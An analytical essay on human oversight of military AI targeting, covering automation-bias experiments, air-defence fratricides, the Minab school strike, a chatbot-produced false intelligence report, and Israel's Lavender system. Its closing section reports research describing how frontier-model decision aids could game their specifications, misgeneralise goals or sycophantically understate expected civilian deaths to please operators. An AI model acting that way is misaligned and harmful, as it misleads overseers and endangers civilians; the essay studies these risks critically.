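The study's sample of over 2,000 participants is large enough, but its design limits what it can show. According to a description of the project, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts, and a key question was whether they would defer more to the AI. This comparison can show whether people treat an AI source differently from a human one, but not, by itself, whether they rely too much on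 either.

Officers can be less willing to follow an AI system than a human analyst and still show automation bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 officers approve a strike recommended by a human analyst, while 55 of another 100 approve the same strike when an AI system recommends it. If the target was a civilian and the file contained enough evidence to show it, those 55 officers accepted a wrong recommendation from a machine, which is automation bias as most psychologists define it. To measure this bias, the experiment would have to include recommendations that the researchers knew were wrong and that careful participants could recognise as wrong.

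The finding of aversion needs a similar check. Officers who know nothing about a system's record may reasonably want more evidence before using it for a strike that could kill many civilians. The officers' caution would cause avoidable errors if the real system was more accurate than the analysts, but approval rates alone cannot show whether it was.

### What do explanations change?

In the second part of the Israeli study, the researchers added "explainable AI" features, which help users see why the system made its recommendation. According to the abstract, this reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky says that more detail removed the gap between AI and human intelligence altogether.

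Officers have a good reason to approve an AI system's recommendation more readily when they can see the evidence. If the system only labels a building a command post, they have to rely on how much they trust the system overall. If it also lists intercepted calls and recent visitors, they can judge the specific case, and it matters less whether a person or a machine collected the facts.

But an explanation can also persuade people to accept a bad recommendation. A list of three suspicious facts may look convincing even if they could all be innocent, or if the system has left out a fourth fact that points the other way. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are simplistic or hard to understand can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. They add that the best designs encourage users to check the machine's output independently.

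Explanations improve supervision if they lead officers to approve more of the lawful strikes and no more of the mistaken ones, or to reject more of the mistaken ones. A rise in approvals alone therefore does not show that supervision has improved. If explanations raised approval from 55% to 70% for good and bad recommendations alike, the aversion in the invented example above would disappear, but officers would also approve more mistaken strikes and more civilians would die.

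Even a lasting reluctance to follow AI might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 90% of the human-led process's targets and only half of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes a year with the first and about 9,000 with the second. Mistaken approvals could also rise, even though each officer was more sceptical than before.

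### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed the attitudes of a more senior group. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55, each read nine versions of a story in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology during a large war against an equally powerful enemy. They rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

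This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary many features of a description and estimate how much each one matters. Lushenko varied nine features, including the AI's purpose and precision, how far humans controlled it, who regulated it and how many civilians died. The method is useful when people care about several things at once, because they must weigh those things together and cannot call them all important.

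On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was .59 for systems with moderate precision, .62 for substantial precision and .70 for maximum precision. Officers trusted AI somewhat more for gathering intelligence (.68) or protecting forces (.66) than for strikes, and one wrote of trusting it more for jobs such as humanitarian relief. They also preferred some human control to full autonomy. They trusted AI more when it was regulated internationally and when it contributed more to the mission's success.

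Most of these differences are modest. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by .11, less than half a step on the original five-point scale. Even systems with moderate precision scored above the midpoint, so the typical officer leaned slightly towards trust. The ratings were fairly consistent. When officers saw the same description twice, their answers agreed 87% of the time.

Lushenko argues that the results contradict the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers don't trust all AI equally. But participants received no recommendations, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would follow bad ones, and stated trust only weakly predicts what people do.

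The officers' ratings may also be weaker evidence about advice in the war room than the paper's title implies. Lushenko studies AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the story described a technology that army forces use in battle on the ground, in the air or in space. Lushenko thinks officers apply similar standards at every level of war. That may be right, but strategic advice can be wrong in ways that a rating for "precision" does not capture.

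### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants judged | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly hidden aircraft | Changes of answer after advice | Most switching at middling knowledge of AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | Partly hidden aircraft | Acceptance of wrong advice | Cadets accepted it less than half as often as civilians |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | A person on video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | No detectable effect of AI labels |
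| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence about a target | Approval of strikes | Fewer approvals when the source was AI |
| Lushenko | Descriptions of imaginary systems | Stated trust | More trust in precise, non-lethal systems |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured (third column). The same group of officers could approve fewer strikes on AI intelligence than on human intelligence, say they trust precise AI, and still miss many of the AI's errors.

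The participants also differed in how much they could see for themselves. The Australian trainees could watch the person they might shoot, while participants in the aircraft experiment could see most of what they needed in the easier pictures and less in the harder ones. The full sample of 9,000 switched more often on the harder pictures than on the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice. People therefore seem to rely more on any adviser when they can see less. If so, officers working from lists of targets should depend on their sources more than the Australian trainees did, even if they would prefer a human source.

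Higher stakes made the Israeli participants warier of AI, and the American officers trusted it less for strikes than for intelligence work. In both cases, rejecting the AI's advice was the safer choice, at least for civilians. In missile defence, rejecting it is often not the safer choice, and high stakes could push people towards accepting it. None of the five experiments tested this, so their evidence of aversion to AI should not be extended to air-defence crews.

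Warnings probably explain part of the Australian result. West Point cadets switched little more than half as often when they read that the adviser was still being tested, a much milder warning than being told that labels may mislead. A crew that has just heard about a system's faults may behave very differently from one whose commander has praised it, so an armed force could produce either deference or disregard in an experiment by changing a sentence in the briefing.

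These studies differ more from real operations than from one another. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and they had neither a long queue of targets nor months of experience with the system. Press reports said that officers in Gaza approved AI-generated targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues believe those reports were probably wrong, but none of these experiments reproduced the reported conditions.

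Errors were also far more common than in a system that an army had come to trust. The AI was wrong in half of the aircraft trials, and half of the Australian labels were wrong. Yet Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. If a system is wrong once in every 100 recommendations, an officer who carefully checks 50 of them has about a 60% chance of finding no errors, and may reasonably question whether to keep checking.

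## How do crews, rank and time pressure shape supervision in real operations?

In most of the experiments described so far, one person judged a machine's advice alone. Real operators usually belong to a crew or a targeting staff, and several people may see a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Armed forces often count on these extra reviewers to catch mistakes. If one reviewer misses 20 of every 100 bad recommendations, as operator A did, a second who catches 80% of those would let through only 4. But the second reviewer has to judge independently, because someone who approves whatever a colleague has approved would let through all 20.

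The psychologist Linda Skitka found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to justify their performance. She also found that, in a simulated flying task with an imperfect aid, students working in pairs made about as many of these errors as students working alone.

### Why extra people may add little

One reason is diffused responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is 84%, about the same as with a single listener.

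Rank can also discourage people from speaking up. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in about 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying roughly equally. Junior pilots probably find it harder to correct a captain than captains do to correct them, though captains may also take the controls more often when conditions are bad. An operator who doubts a machine's recommendation that the commander has already endorsed has to challenge the commander as well as the recommendation.

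Shared expectations push everyone in a crew towards the same mistake. Five people who have all heard that an attack is coming tend to misread an ambiguous signal in the same direction, so adding a sixth from the same briefing helps very little. Time pressure makes this worse, because a crew with a minute to decide tends to go with whoever spoke first.

### A crew with a robotic vehicle

In the US Army's Wingman project, a crew in one vehicle controls an armed robotic vehicle. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) studied trust and cohesion in such crews by having 28 cadets work in pairs on a simulated gunnery range. One cadet controlled the robot's movement and the other its weapon, while a retired master gunner played the commander. Each pair engaged ten targets. Five were visible for 100 seconds and five for 50 seconds, which is the standard time for crewed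 vehicles.

The researchers collected questionnaires, gunnery scores, voice recordings, facial expressions and signals from wristbands. They concluded that questionnaires and performance scores alone give an incomplete picture of trust within a crew. The experiment did not compare crews under different commanders or test whether close-knit crews catch more of a machine's errors. Cohesion could plausibly help or hurt, since people may find it easier to voice a doubt among friends or be more reluctant to disagree with them.

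Researchers can study teamwork by tracking who speaks to whom, but Schaefer and colleagues could not do so here because the crew's talk was mostly the commander's instructions. In such a crew, a cadet's silence could mean agreement, doubt or a lack of time to speak. Novices had good reason to defer to a master gunner, but that habit becomes dangerous when the commander is wrong and a junior member has better information.

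### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

A common version of the story is that the ship's Aegis combat system identified an airliner and the crew ignored it. The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly and picked up a transponder code of the kind that civil aircraft send. But it did not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, and military aircraft can send such codes too. Identification was the crew's job, and much of what crew members told the captain contradicted the system's own recordings:

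| Shortly before firing | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A civil code | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

The inquiry found that the military code had likely come from another plane on the ground, picked up because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport. It attributed the altitude error to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The display made this error easier to make because it showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

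The crew had reasons to expect an attack. According to intelligence reports, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and might strike around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier, missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, which had not fired at the jet. In its revised rules, the Navy stressed that captains should defend their ships without waiting to be hit.

There were at least three chances for someone to stop the shot. The captain told the regional commander that he intended to fire if the aircraft kept coming, and the commander agreed but told him to warn it first. The commander was relying on the ship's own description of the target, so this approval was not an independent check. An officer on the *Vincennes* said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain acknowledged the remark, but the officer had not asked him to hold fire, and confident reports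 of a descending fighter followed.

The third chance was on a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*. Its captain, David Carlson, had judged the aircraft harmless but did not challenge the *Vincennes* before it fired. He had no clear duty to do so, and the cruiser's crew, with a more advanced radar, might well have known something he did not. The two captains reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft. Real operations rarely offer a closer comparison of operators, but it is still a poor one because only the captain of the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle. Carlson later criticised the *Vincennes* as too aggressive, but his criticism is weak evidence about its captain's temperament.

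Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat their Aegis case as one in which bias against automation caused harm. That description only partly fits the *Vincennes*. The crew's reports departed from accurate data, but there is little sign that anyone distrusted Aegis. The crew seem to have thought they were reporting what the machines showed.

### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

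On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot crew made the opposite mistake by accepting a machine's wrong classification. The battery was tracking a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, but the system displayed it as a missile that homes in on radars, apparently heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment did not reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

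According to the British inquiry, the crew had followed their rules. The classification criteria were too broad, and part of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of friendly traffic. The inquiry report also said that a delay might have saved the Tornado, because the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

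The next day, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft; nobody died. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down the Navy F/A-18 described earlier. The system's wrong classification, the crew's belief in it and the tactical director's ambiguous order all contributed. The crew and the director could each have assumed that someone else still had to decide whether to fire.

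In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and to run the system largely automatically. This would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms along with 9 real ones, so 82% of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that expected missiles and had rarely seen the system fail would have found it hard to believe that most of its warnings were false.

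Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. On an Aegis ship, officers set rules in advance for what the system may do on its own, and the captain, who is aboard, is responsible for every shot. They conclude that organisations can build automation bias into their training and procedures, and that efforts to reduce it can succeed without preventing every accident. Both conclusions are reasonable, but a handful of accidents is too little evidence to tell which service supervises better. A Patriot battery on land and a cruiser at sea also face different threats and have different information.

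A more recent accident shows that a bias towards the human does not prevent mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was helping to defend an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthis. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the cruiser's crew mistook a returning US Navy jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship fired at two jets within about a minute. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

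The first clear warning outside the cruiser came from a legal officer on the strike group's staff, who noticed that one of the supposed missiles was showing in blue, the colour for friendly forces. Soon afterwards, someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread, but according to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Both missiles were probably already in the air by then, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet, but it could have mattered a great deal to the third. The staff seems to have had the information it needed within seconds, but no one who saw it as their job to act.

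### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Petrov's job was clearer, because his standing orders were to pass on what the warning system detected. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with the United States were very tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

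Petrov believed that the warning was false, and ground radar had not confirmed it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. But by his own account, Petrov did telephone headquarters, and he reported a malfunction rather than an attack. The difference matters for supervision because he told his superiors how to interpret the machine's output rather than keeping his doubt to himself. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

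Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that his civilian education had helped. This fits the idea that rank and training affect who objects, but it is one man's explanation of his own success. He was also an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, which may have mattered more than any independence of mind. He had no power to launch missiles himself, and other officers and the Soviet leadership would also have had to believe the warning, so nobody can say whether his decision prevented a war.

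### The Chinese ship, 2026

A false warning went much further during the US war with Iran in 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story from September, describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring.

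Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on CNN's reporting. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The software combined public sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

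Ynet attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both could be right, since the analyst adopted the chatbot's answer. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. It relied on anonymous sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

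Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has reported what checks the analyst made or how much time there was for them. The term is less apt for the officers who read the report, because they seem to have learned only at the end that AI had helped produce it. Until then they would have thought they were relying on a colleague, so even perfectly calibrated trust in chatbots could not have helped them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their information came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the sources.

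In the usual two-person check, the second reviewer knows that the first was a machine. In this case, the formatting hid the machine's role. A chatbot's tentative answer became a document that looked like any other, and each person who passed it on could have made it seem better established. Someone eventually checked it, and the check worked. What prompted the check is unknown, though that may be the most useful fact about the case.

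### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Other counts are higher. President Trump said in March that Iran was responsible, but gave no evidence. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September.

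The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike begins with an outdated record in US databases, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. At least some analysts had noticed these changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

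Sources disagree about the AI's role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System recommended attacking the school, among other sites, and that some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old data. Reviewers who had the outdated record and did not compare new satellite images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier US strikes on the wrong people or places, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42.

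These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People compiling a target list by hand could have included the school because of the same record, so the mistake probably didn't require AI, but AI could have made it harder to catch. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and a new recommendation can make it seem that the old record has been rechecked. Insiders' claims that people trusted Maven too much are the most direct evidence of automation bias here, but anonymous sources on either side may have reasons to blame the software or defend it. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but that person could have made it without checking anything.

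Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds, although planners could have prepared many of the strikes before the war. Unlike in the air-defence cases, the time pressure came from the schedule. The Patriot crew had a minute because they thought a missile was approaching. A school is a fixed target, so whoever set the schedule could have allowed more time to check it.

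The error did not necessarily come from a lack of reviewers either. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Both could do their jobs well and still approve a strike on a school if the file lists it as a military base. Someone has to check whether the file is still accurate. Civilian-harm specialists might have done so at Minab, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, has said that targeting had declined as a career. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he could barely find people for those jobs as early as 2017, and he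 sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has also upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. Whether these checks help will depend on their sources. A comparison with recent satellite images could have caught the error at Minab, but checking the same database again would have repeated it.

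### What the cases leave out

Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Readers who find the *Vincennes* crew's mistake incredible, or Petrov's decision obvious, are probably making this error. The *Vincennes* investigators could replay the ship's recordings for weeks and pick out the one transponder code that mattered, while the crew had only a few minutes to decide, during a gun battle, with many signals that turned out to mean nothing.

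Secrecy limits what is known about the newer cases more than the old ones. The Pentagon began an independent investigation of the Minab strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had not published them or announced a date, and Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Most of what the public knows about how operators used Maven that day therefore comes from people whose names and roles are unknown. There is no public inquiry into the case of the Chinese ship.

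The largest gap in the evidence concerns the occasions when supervision worked. When an officer prevents a disaster by rejecting a bad recommendation, nobody investigates. Without a count of those occasions, the number of disasters is a poor measure of how good the supervisors were. Suppose that two armed forces each kill friendly aircrew five times. If the first force's systems had wrongly marked friendly aircraft as targets 50 times and the second's had done so 5,000 times, the first force's crews would have stopped 90% of the errors and the second's 99.9%.

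Cases in which operators wrongly reject a system's advice are just as hard to count. If an analyst dismisses a correct warning about a weapons shipment, the ship continues on its way and the analyst may never learn of the mistake.

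## What happens when the operator, the command or the machine has the wrong objective?

An operator can know exactly how reliable a system is and still misuse it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, treats automation bias as the chief danger in human-machine teams and proposes managing it through testing, training and better procedures. These measures help an operator who wants the right result but misjudges the machine, though they do much less when the operator, the command or the machine has the wrong objective.

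An operator may want revenge for dead friends, approval from a superior or a quick end to the shift. A command may reward officers for speed or for the number of targets they produce, partly because both are easy to count. A machine may optimise a measurable substitute for what its designers intended, such as how closely a person's phone records resemble a known militant's. These problems can arise even when everyone correctly judges how often the machine is right.

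### The threshold for approval

A simple decision rule shows how motive affects a decision separately from trust. Suppose that an operator has looked at the evidence and believes that a target is lawful with probability p. Let Cw be the cost of a wrongful strike and Cm the cost of missing a lawful target. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × Cm. An operator who wants the lower expected cost should therefore approve only if:

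p ≥ Cw / (Cw + Cm)

The threshold depends only on how bad the operator considers one error relative to the other. For an operator who considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed strike, it is 9 / (9 + 1), or .9. If the two seem equally bad, it is .5.

Suppose a machine gives a target a .7 probability of being lawful, and two operators trust this figure equally. The operator with the .9 threshold rejects the target, and the one with the .5 threshold approves it. If the figure is accurate, then over 100 such targets the second operator would approve 30 unlawful strikes, while the first would reject 70 lawful targets. Better calibration might not resolve their disagreement, since neither would change their decision if they learned that the machine's .7 really meant .6.

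A desire for revenge lowers the threshold for striking because the operator cares less about killing the wrong person, or more about letting an enemy escape. A desire for approval makes the operator weigh harm to their own career instead of harm to other people. If superiors complain about missed targets but never hear about wrongful strikes, the operator's own Cw is close to zero, and so is the threshold. Wanting to go home instead affects how long the operator looks at the evidence. An operator who stops when the estimate is .7 might have found, five minutes later, a fact that moved it to .95 or .2.

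The rule illustrates how motive affects an operator's decision and is not a legal test. International humanitarian law does not let operators lower their standard of proof because they care less about civilians. The rule also leaves out everyone near the target, which matters greatly in the best-known case.

### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli army used two AI systems to produce targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings that the army says militants use, and Lavender marks people. *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, published in The Conversation, cites a report that Gospel produced targets "almost automatically". The most detailed account of Lavender is Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reprinted by the AI Incident Database. It draws on accounts from six anonymous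 Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm it was a man.

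If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take one person about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. A closer check was possible, but it would have greatly slowed the bombing. The check officers made could not catch the most common error B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

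Kahn and colleagues think that reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. But if the officers' account is accurate, automation bias does not describe it well, because the officers could have trusted the machine exactly as much as its accuracy warranted. B. knew the error rate and said that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer said that the army treated mistakes statistically and went ahead.

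A 90% success rate would just meet an operator's threshold of .9, but only if everyone on the list were equally likely to be a militant. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower score. If a list of 1,000 people were 90% accurate and a lower cut-off added 500 more, of whom 60% were militants, the number of errors would triple, from 100 to 300. The longer list would still be 80% accurate, but the added people's 60% average would be far below the threshold. A sample taken before the change would not show the extra errors.

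The officers also described limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant. On several occasions it allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. US forces express such limits as a non-combatant casualty value, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. A US general whom Abraham quotes said that in the campaign against Islamic State, the value for a low-level commander was typically zero, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

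With limits this high, better identification would have saved relatively few lives. If 100 strikes hit 90 militants and 10 men wrongly marked as militants, and each strike killed the permitted 15 bystanders, 1,510 civilians would die. If all 100 targets were militants, 1,500 would die. These are upper limits, since many strikes would have killed fewer people, but the machine's accuracy could matter far less than the number of deaths commanders were prepared to accept.

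### Israel's denials

The Israeli army rejects the account. It told the two publications that no such kill list existed and that its AI tools merely assist officers. It said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate, and that officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because an army's directives can require an independent examination while officers under pressure only listen for a male voice. But the army also denied that the kill list existed, and the two accounts cannot both be right about that.

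The officers' accounts also conflict. One said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Six people who served in different places might all be honest and still misremember dates or generalise from their own unit. A separate investigation carried by the NZ Herald relied on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. In it, Steven Feldstein, who researches the use of AI in war, said the army appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties.

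More testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors say in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and that the film is about orders and policies rather than departures from them. Grobman (2026) objects in *NAZA’s allegation of a system* that the film presents part of the targeting chain as the whole, because intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to decisions made elsewhere. Zlochin (2026) argues in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that the army designed the system to minimise casualties, and doubts that the witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe.

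Their objection is a good reason to be careful with what an analyst says about a general's intentions, but it is weaker against testimony about the analyst's own work. One of Abraham's sources said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. An estimate can also settle a decision in practice if nobody later in the chain checks it.

### Who set the thresholds?

If the officers are right, commanders made most of the important choices. They accepted a 10% error rate, set the number of civilians who could die and treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank. According to B., the civilian limit fell from 15 to 5 after the first week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and then the army raised it again. He also described superiors shouting for more targets. An operator who was better at judging Lavender's reliability would have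 faced the same limits and the same pressure to find targets.

Political leaders may also have pressed the army to strike more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. According to the newspaper, the chief of staff said the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the army said it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, argues that political leaders had the motive for mass killing and that AI made it possible. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* more cautiously claims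 that AI made existing failures worse and made it harder to see who was accountable.

Junior officers also made choices of their own, so the blame does not fall on commanders alone. One officer said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes, "totally of my own accord". The command had made a high number of attacks seem normal, but nobody had ordered him to do this. If he had cared more about wrongful strikes, he might not have added those people that day.

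The officers described the mood after 7 October as vindictive, though one stressed that nobody had told them the goal was revenge. B., who had lost people himself, saw this mood as a reason to trust a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about identification, because grief cannot change how Lavender scores a phone record, but it can change the score at which people choose to attack and the number of bystanders they are willing to kill. B. added that the machine's coldness "made it easier", which sounds like the moral buffering described earlier. Nobody measured how vengeful these officers were, so their accounts cannot show how much of the bombing came from their own feelings and how much from policy.

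### What the machine was looking for

Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched for people who shared them. But a person can resemble a militant in surveillance data without being a lawful target, and accuracy checks can miss such errors. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the training data, which included employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and civil defence workers. A system trained on such data would give higher scores to other people with similar civilian patterns of communication. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would count those people as correctly identified. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about Lavender, makes a similar point in its title.

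A substitute can also stop working when conditions change. A book by the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine and lists frequent changes of phone or address as features that could raise a person's score. Such changes might suggest in peacetime that someone is hiding, but nearly everyone makes them in a war that has driven most people from their homes. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used these features or adjusted for the war.

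Newer systems based on frontier AI models may acquire wrong objectives that nobody chose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe three ways this could happen:

- In *specification gaming*, developers accidentally reward something slightly different from what they want. A system might learn to recommend minor targets that are easy to confirm over important ones that are not.
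- In *goal misgeneralisation*, a goal that worked in training works badly elsewhere. A system rewarded for following existing doctrine may do poorly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.
- In *sycophancy*, a system tells people what they want to hear. It might play down expected civilian deaths when an accurate figure would get in the way of the mission.

Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with frontier models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways present the military versions as plausible but report no case from a real operation. Sycophancy is the most worrying of the three for supervision because it biases a machine's errors toward what the operator wants. An operator who wants to strike would receive low casualty estimates and might see no reason to doubt them, while a more cautious operator using the same software might receive higher ones.

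### Does producing more lawful targets erode restraint?

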